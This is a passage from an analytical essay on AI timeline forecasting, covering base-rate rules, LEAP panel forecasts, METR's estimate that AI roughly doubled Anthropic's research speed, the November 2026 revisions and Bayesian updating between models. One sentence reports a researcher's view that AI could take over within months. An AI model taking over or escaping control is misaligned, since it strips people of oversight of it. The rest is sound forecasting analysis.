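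There is a good argument for ignoring the early years. If nobody could have built transformative AI with the computers of 1970, its absence then was certain whether it was going to take 60 years or 600, so its absence then is not evidence about how long it will take. This justifies discarding the early failures, but it doesn't justify the further assumption in Gott's rule that the present is a random moment in the period that began in 2012.

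People choose 2012 and 2020 as start dates because they know what followed. Restarting the clock with every wave of progress will always make the milestone look close. In 1986, someone caught up in the expert-systems boom could have started the clock in 1980 and given human-level AI a 63 percent chance of arriving by 1996.

The 2012 start also has a short track record. At the end of 2016, it would have implied a 71 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, while the 1956 start would have implied 14 percent. Transformative AI did not arrive in those ten years, which favors the 1956 start by a likelihood ratio of 3. This is fairly weak evidence against the restart.

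A more principled restart would follow a rule that also works for other technologies, such as counting from the first useful device built with the method that eventually succeeded. We can apply that rule to powered flight because we know which method succeeded, but to apply it to AI we would have to know that deep learning will reach the milestone, which is much of what people disagree about.

Counting research effort makes the choice of start date matter much less. If AI research has grown by 11 percent a year, about three quarters of all the work has happened since 2012, so recent years get most of the weight even without a recent start date. Under Davidson's rule, starting in 2012 or 2020 raises the ten-year chance only from 2.6 percent to 3.1 or 3.2 percent.

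### What the LEAP panel expected in spring 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the human labor.

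The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the experts' even-odds date is somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from two different questions. The chance by the end of 2036 would be a little under 20 percent, which is between the figures from Gott's rule and the power law, although the experts knew far more about AI than its age.

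The same panel also forecast AI's importance on a scale that puts electricity, a "technology of the century," at level 8, agriculture, a "technology of the millennium," at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 24 percent chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10. If the Industrial Revolution belongs at level 9 or above, these add up to a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040, well above the 20 percent for AGI by 2039.

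The two answers may be consistent, because AI could transform the economy without beating professionals in every occupation, as Karnofsky's definition allows. But a few very high estimates can also raise an average much more than a median.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts went out of date before the survey closed. Panelists predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The medians were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey ended, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered before AI's biggest mathematical results of the year, so its members might well give earlier dates now.

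### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In November 2026 new evidence appeared on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, the question that matters most for short forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

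The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks or because their earlier scores were too low.

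According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

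Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help its competitors. The company's own figures provide some support. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. But both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent.

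If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers far more than twice as fast, because a model's abilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, and researchers directly improve only the algorithms (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If both had contributed equally and computing power kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three for this multiple.

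Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the labor required grows with the square of the rate of discovery, so doubling the rate requires four times as much labor and tripling it requires nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

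Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation is very rough, as she says, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Still, if AI has made researchers ten times as fast and keeps improving, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Extrapolations of another Anthropic figure differ widely depending on the curve chosen. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026, AI did 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. A straight line through these two points reaches 100 percent in about November 2027. The spread of a technology more often follows an S-shaped curve, which would reach 92 percent by January 2027. We can't tell from two points which curve is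 right, or whether the last few percent will take much longer than the rest.

### The November revisions

The AI Futures Project responded within a week. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their higher threshold, a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

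Their older model had not predicted METR's result. They calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is about what one gets by attributing 80 percent of the measured speed-up to AI. In August, the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. That same month, Lifland and colleagues had reported that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

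How far a 4 percent surprise should move someone depends partly on how much they trust the measurement. Suppose a faster model would have given the observation a 40 percent chance. If METR's estimate is exact, it favors the faster model by ten to one. But suppose there is an even chance that the estimate is unreliable, and that an unreliable estimate would come out this high 20 percent of the time under either model. The probability of the observation is then 30 percent under the faster model and 12 percent under the slower one, so the likelihood ratio drops to 2.5. These numbers are invented, but doubt about a measurement weakens the evidence in this way whatever the numbers are.

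Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get new dates. They got the second half of 2027 by extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgment, and mid-2028 by extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

That last method deserves the least trust. Fewer than one in 25 runs of even the most aggressive version matched the speed-up, so the forecast depends on a few extreme runs of a model that had just failed. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later again. They published quickly, warned that there might be errors, and could not settle on why the old model was wrong.

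The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 percent, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also suspects that many people were catching up on evidence they should have used months earlier.

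For comparison, Metaculus users gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions. The forecast dates from February 2026, before any of this year's biggest results.

| Forecast | When made | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, by agreement of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
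| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI, by four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
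| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |

### Reasons for doubt

Someone can accept every benchmark result and still expect transformative AI to take a long time. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward human-level AI, and less about how fast scores will rise. METR's estimate does little to settle this disagreement, because it also mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

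Others doubt that faster work by AI leads to faster results. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October report in Ars Technica about a study in which programmers using AI coding agents produced more code but did not finish more software, because people still had to review all the code. Anthropic may be less affected by this than most companies, since it says AI does a growing share of its research with little supervision.

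Institutions may be slower still. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the policy researcher Andrea Castagna points out that an army with a superintelligent computer for military work can't necessarily fit it into twenty years of strategic documents. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again*, rejects the idea of a sudden arrival. She argues that superintelligence could be said to have been under way for the 10,000 years since people began to write, and that some work, such as caring for a disabled person, will never scale as software does.

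If Bryson is right, "when will it arrive?" has no good answer, and forecasters should ask how fast particular things will change. But her argument doesn't show that the changes will be slow.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also skeptical that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop. He predicted the rise of cheap solar power and batteries long before most people did, so it is hard to dismiss him as someone who underestimates exponential growth.

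A small 2025 survey suggests that the largest disagreement is about what happens after AI research speeds up. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median probability was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 percent.

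The experts and superforecasters disagreed about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers, and people's decisions, to hinder such changes.

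Transformative AI need not double energy use in a year, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But METR's 2026 report is evidence about the speed of AI research, so someone who mainly doubts the later step to economic change need not revise their forecast much.

### Combining the forecasts

Nobody has to choose a single method. A forecaster can give each one a weight, multiply it by the chance that method gives, and add up the results. Take Top-Expert-Dominating AI as the milestone and the end of 2028 as the deadline. The following weights and chances are only illustrative:

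| Model | Weight now | Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: AI keeps accelerating its own development | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Trend: progress continues at about its recent pace | 35% | 25% | 8.75% |
| Age rule: only the wait since 1956 counts | 25% | 3% | 0.75% |
| Total | 100% | | 41.5% |

The total depends mostly on the weight of the fast model. Halving that weight to 20 percent and splitting the rest equally between the other two lowers the total to 28 percent. Raising the age rule's chance from 3 to 10 percent adds less than two points. The choice between Gott's, Laplace's and Davidson's rules therefore makes very little difference to a short-term forecast by someone who takes current evidence seriously. It matters more for longer periods, and for people who give the age rule most of the weight.

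This forecast is for an AI that can outdo top experts, but transformative AI must also change society. If the forecaster thinks an AI of this kind that arrives by 2028 has a 50 percent chance of transforming the economy by the end of 2036, this route adds about 21 percentage points to the ten-year forecast. The forecaster would also add the chance that the AI arrives after 2028 and still does so in time, and the chance that a less capable system transforms the economy first.

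### Committing in advance

The main benefit of writing down such a table in 2026 is that it fixes how much to change one's mind in 2029. If the end of 2028 comes without the milestone, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the chance that its model gave to that outcome:

| Model | Weight × chance of no arrival | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.080 | 14% |
| Trend | 0.35 × 0.75 = 0.263 | 45% |
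| Age rule | 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.243 | 41% |

The middle column adds up to 0.585, and dividing each entry by that total gives the new weights. The fast model loses about two thirds of its weight. The age rule gains a good deal of weight because it predicted the outcome, even though that outcome was likely anyway.

Next, the forecaster needs the chance of arrival in 2029 or 2030. Suppose the fast model then gives 50 percent for those two years, the trend model 25 percent and the age rule 3 percent. With the new weights, the total is 19 percent, less than half of the 41.5 percent for 2027 and 2028. A forecaster who still says "40 percent in the next two years" at the end of 2028 would need new evidence. A forecaster would also need new evidence to say that the whole idea has been refuted, since 14 percent is far from zero.

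If the milestone does arrive by the end of 2028, the weights become 77, 21 and 2 percent. This update is less useful in practice because the forecast will no longer be needed, but it would affect how much to trust the same methods on other questions.

The forecaster also has to commit to a way of updating if people slow AI down on purpose. The November forecasts assume that they won't, but Mowshowitz thinks companies or governments might. Suppose a slowdown cuts the chance of arrival by 2028 to 10 percent under the fast model and 5 percent under the trend model. If transformative AI then fails to arrive by 2028, the weights would be 39, 36 and 26 percent, almost the same as before, because a deliberate delay gives little evidence about how soon the milestone would otherwise have come. To keep this from excusing any missed forecast, the forecaster should define a slowdown beforehand, for example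 as a year in which no leading company trains a model with more computing power than the year before.

Waiting until 2029 to update would also be wasteful, because the forecaster can write down what each model implies about measurements in 2027, such as another estimate like METR's. Suppose the chance that AI progress will be at least 2.5 times its old rate by the end of 2027 is 70 percent under the fast model and 20 percent under the trend model. An age rule doesn't cover such measurements, so the forecaster has to imagine a world where the wait is long, and might put the chance there at 10 percent. If the speed-up appears, the fast model's weight rises from 40 to 75 percent. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 19 percent, nearly as low as after two years without the milestone.

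Mowshowitz concludes from the same uncertainty that a plan is bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives after 2027, or if it assumes arrival in 2027 and has no fallback.

### Correcting for late forecasts without doing it twice

How much earlier to move forecasters' dates for AI milestones depends heavily on which past errors one looks at. Forecasters have recently put many milestones too late. In August 2025, for example, Todd expected AI to score 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it scored 94 percent in September 2026, after about a fifth of the predicted wait. The AI 2027 scenario was instead too early, with each step in 2025 taking about one and a half times as long as predicted.

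Applying these two ratios to the LEAP experts' median of 2050, which is 24 years away, gives 2031 and 2062. Neither is a sensible forecast, because Todd's error concerned one mathematics benchmark and the other error concerned an unusually fast scenario, while the LEAP question covers every non-physical occupation. Forecasts of GDP and employment have needed no correction so far.

A moderate adjustment seems reasonable for milestones that depend mainly on what AI can do. Cutting the remaining wait by a quarter to a half would move the LEAP median to between 2038 and 2044. The size of the cut is a judgment, and someone who thinks the recent errors came mostly from mathematics and coding would cut less. Little evidence supports any adjustment for milestones that depend on companies, governments or physical equipment.

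Anyone adjusting a forecast for the forecaster's past errors also needs to know whether the forecaster has already done so. Todd says he had fixed the two mistakes behind his slow forecasts by the end of 2025, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Moving his 2026 forecasts earlier because of his 2025 errors would correct for the same mistakes twice. The same applies to anyone who revised a date in November 2026 after admitting their forecasts had been too slow.

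Corrections in the other direction can also go wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this further. By November, they calculated that AI's help with research was five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had begun forecasting slower progress in February would have had to reverse that correction nine months later.

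Double counting is easy to miss when a forecaster combines models. Suppose the record of late forecasts leads someone to raise the trend model's chance of arrival by 2028 from 25 to 40 percent. In the illustrative example, this raises the combined forecast from 41.5 to 47 percent. The forecaster could instead leave the trend model unchanged and raise the fast model's weight to 55 percent, with 30 percent for the trend model and 15 percent for the age rule, which gives 52 percent. Making both changes gives 56 percent, but the second change needs its own evidence, because using the record of late forecasts to justify both would count it twice.

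The November revisions carry a similar risk, because Cotra, Lifland and colleagues, and several of the people Mowshowitz quotes were all responding to the same METR report. Someone who has already updated on that report should not update again for each well-known person who changed their mind because of it. A revision justifies a further update only if it contains a new argument, such as Cotra's calculation of how much faster the researchers must be working, or evidence that the public report leaves out.
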